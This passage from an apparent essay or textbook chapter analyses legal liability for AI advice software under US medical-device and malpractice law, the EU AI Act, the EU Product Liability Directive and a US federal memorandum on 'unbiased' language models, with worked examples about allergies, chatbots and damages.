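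The exemption covers only software for professionals. The FDA applies its other digital health policies to software for patients and caregivers if it meets the definition of a device. Patients are usually less able than doctors to judge the basis of a recommendation, which is a good reason for the FDA to remain able to regulate software made for them.

Whether a clinician is liable for harm is mainly a matter for state malpractice law, which requires her to give the care that a reasonably competent clinician would have given. But the exemption weakens one possible defence. If the software is exempt from regulation because clinicians can check its reasoning, a clinician who followed it without checking can't easily argue that she had no choice but to trust it. She has a better argument if the software is a regulated device whose reasoning she could not inspect and she had no specific reason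 to doubt it.

The legal test may be unfair to doctors because it concerns what the maker *intends* the software to enable, not what happens on a ward. Suppose a hospital's software makes 60 recommendations in a shift, and each takes five minutes to check properly, or five hours in total. The doctor could review any one of them but not all, and if she misses a bad one, a court may ask why she didn't look. She would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The maker can still face a lawsuit over defective software, and the hospital over the workload, but both can point to a professional who made the final decision.

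Two other US rules can limit a patient's claim against the maker. In most states, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom courts call a "learned intermediary". This makes sense if the doctor understands the warning and knows the patient. And in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest form of review. A patient harmed by such a device may be able to sue only her doctor, even though the maker controlled the design. Most medical software reaches the market by less demanding routes, which give makers much less of this protection.

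### When does a user become a provider?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. Someone who uses one to order their own lunch is neither, because the Act does not count personal use as deployment.

Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or judges whether people can repay a loan, and many medical devices. The provider must manage risks, test the system, explain its limits and design it so that people can oversee it and override its output. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority, and ensure that any data it controls are relevant. Under the original timetable, most of these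 duties would apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

The division of liability closely matches what each party controls. The deployer is responsible for the data it supplies and the people it puts in charge, while the provider is responsible for the design. The provider must also warn deployers about foreseeable misuse.

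A deployer that takes over enough of the provider's control also takes on the provider's duties. For example, an employer might use software that ranks applicants by weighting their experience, qualifications and test results.

| What the employer does | Does it become the provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|
| Changes the weights within limits that the maker planned for and assessed | No |
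| Puts its own name on the software | Yes |
| Retrains the software in a way the maker had not planned, so that it may no longer meet the Act's requirements | Yes |
| Sets up a general AI model, which its maker did not intend for hiring, to rank applicants | Yes |

The maker therefore remains responsible for the design when a user only configures the tool. In the cases in the last two rows, the original maker must still give the new provider the information it needs, unless the maker clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The firm that told hospitals not to use its lunch tool for medical diets would have been in a similar position.

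The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a computing threshold for the general models behind many AI assistants. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies that adapt a large model will come close to that threshold. But computing power is a crude measure of influence over advice, since a restaurant chain can change what a model recommends by adding one sentence of standing instructions, which takes almost no computing power.

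The AI Act relies on regulators and fines. It does not give an injured person a right to compensation, which has to come from other laws.

### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It entered into force in December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. These products include stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024).

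An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claim is at least likely to be true and the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

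This would help a diner with a nut allergy who fell ill because the lunch tool skipped the last line of an ingredient list, since she could not examine the program herself. The maker could not avoid liability by arguing that the fault came from a later update, because the directive holds makers responsible for defects in updates under their control. The maker could not rely on a disclaimer either.

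The law is less clear when a program works as designed but gives wrong advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for joint pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical newspaper. The new directive likewise excludes information from its definition of a product, but it includes software. A maker might argue that its AI model merely gave bad information, like the column. The injured diner could reply that the software's purpose is to produce safe recommendations, and that people are entitled to expect an adviser on food to handle allergies safely. Her argument seems stronger, but courts have yet to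 settle the point.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so Flora could not use it to recover savings she lost by following a bad investment questionnaire. She also could not use it to claim for having eaten a factory-farmed chicken.

People who lose only money have to rely on other laws. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It wrongly told him he could apply after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. The Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why the passenger should have known that one part of the website was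 more reliable than another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Anyone claiming that a company or a professional user was careless therefore has to rely on national law, which differs between member states.

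### "Ideological neutrality" in government contracts

The rules discussed so far require makers to serve users well, but the US executive order of July 2025 requires neutrality from makers who want to sell language models to federal agencies. Vought (2025) quotes the order's two principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the models' output unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

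The memorandum dates from December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and new contracts for language models must include the principles. A supplier must provide at least a usage policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, including bias test results, the model's standing instructions and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memorandum as in force. It will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

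The phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tools" suggests neutral content, which no supplier of a language model could deliver, because truth-seeking and refusing to help a poisoner are both value judgments. But the more precise sentence about developers requires much less. It covers only judgments that they build in *intentionally*, and it exempts those that the user asks for or can easily find out about. This is close to the neutrality of intentions that Patten considered too lax. The sentence requires neither neutral treatment nor neutral effects, so a model that served religious users worse because of an accident of training would comply.

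A supplier can probably meet this narrower standard by documenting its choices and letting users configure the model. It is harder to know what counts as "ideological". The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, which is a contested political judgment. The agency that pays for the model also decides whether to demand a correction, so a cautious supplier might move the model's answers towards the views of whoever is in power. It is also unclear how the exception for users applies when an agency writes the standing instructions and its employees never see them, because the values in those instructions come from the customer but are not readily accessible to the person reading the advice.

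The available tests do not settle whether a model's advice is neutral. The memorandum gives paired requests on political topics as an example of a test, and Anthropic already uses this method. But in Pradhan and colleagues' experiments, models that argued either side equally well on request still gave one-sided advice. Hickok (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, also criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

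### Where the law departs from blame

Much of this law assigns liability according to control and knowledge, but courts also have to decide who should pay, which depends partly on who can bear the cost. Suppose a firm tests a cooking assistant as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect and still misses a fault that a specialist laboratory could have found. The fault injures two of its million users, at a cost of €50,000 each. The firm may deserve no moral blame, but under the EU directive it would normally have to pay unless nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time. Spread over all the users, the cost is 10 cents each, and the firm can insure against it, whereas the two injured users would otherwise have to bear all of it themselves.

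The law also separates what an injured person can collect from what each party deserves to pay. Suppose a diner's allergic reaction costs her €10,000, and the tool's maker and the supplier of its ingredient data are both liable. Under the directive, she can claim the full amount from either of them. If a court thinks the maker's share is 70% and the supplier has gone bankrupt, the maker still owes her €10,000. It pays €3,000 more than its share so that she is fully compensated. The court could reduce the award if she had been careless herself, for example by ignoring a clear warning, but not merely because a third party had contributed to the accident.

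Negligence law separates liability from blame in a different way, by judging people against a general standard. A newly qualified doctor who does her best but falls below the level of a competent clinician can be liable for the harm she causes, even if her inexperience makes her less blameworthy. One argument for this rule is that patients can't easily find out how experienced each doctor is, and another is that the doctor or her hospital usually has insurance.

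The law sometimes requires less than morality does. The secret bonus for chicken wronged the thrifty diner, but it did not change his order, so he has no loss to recover in court. A regulator could still act, because EU consumer law bans traders from showing search results without disclosing payments for a higher ranking, even if the payment didn't change what a particular customer bought.
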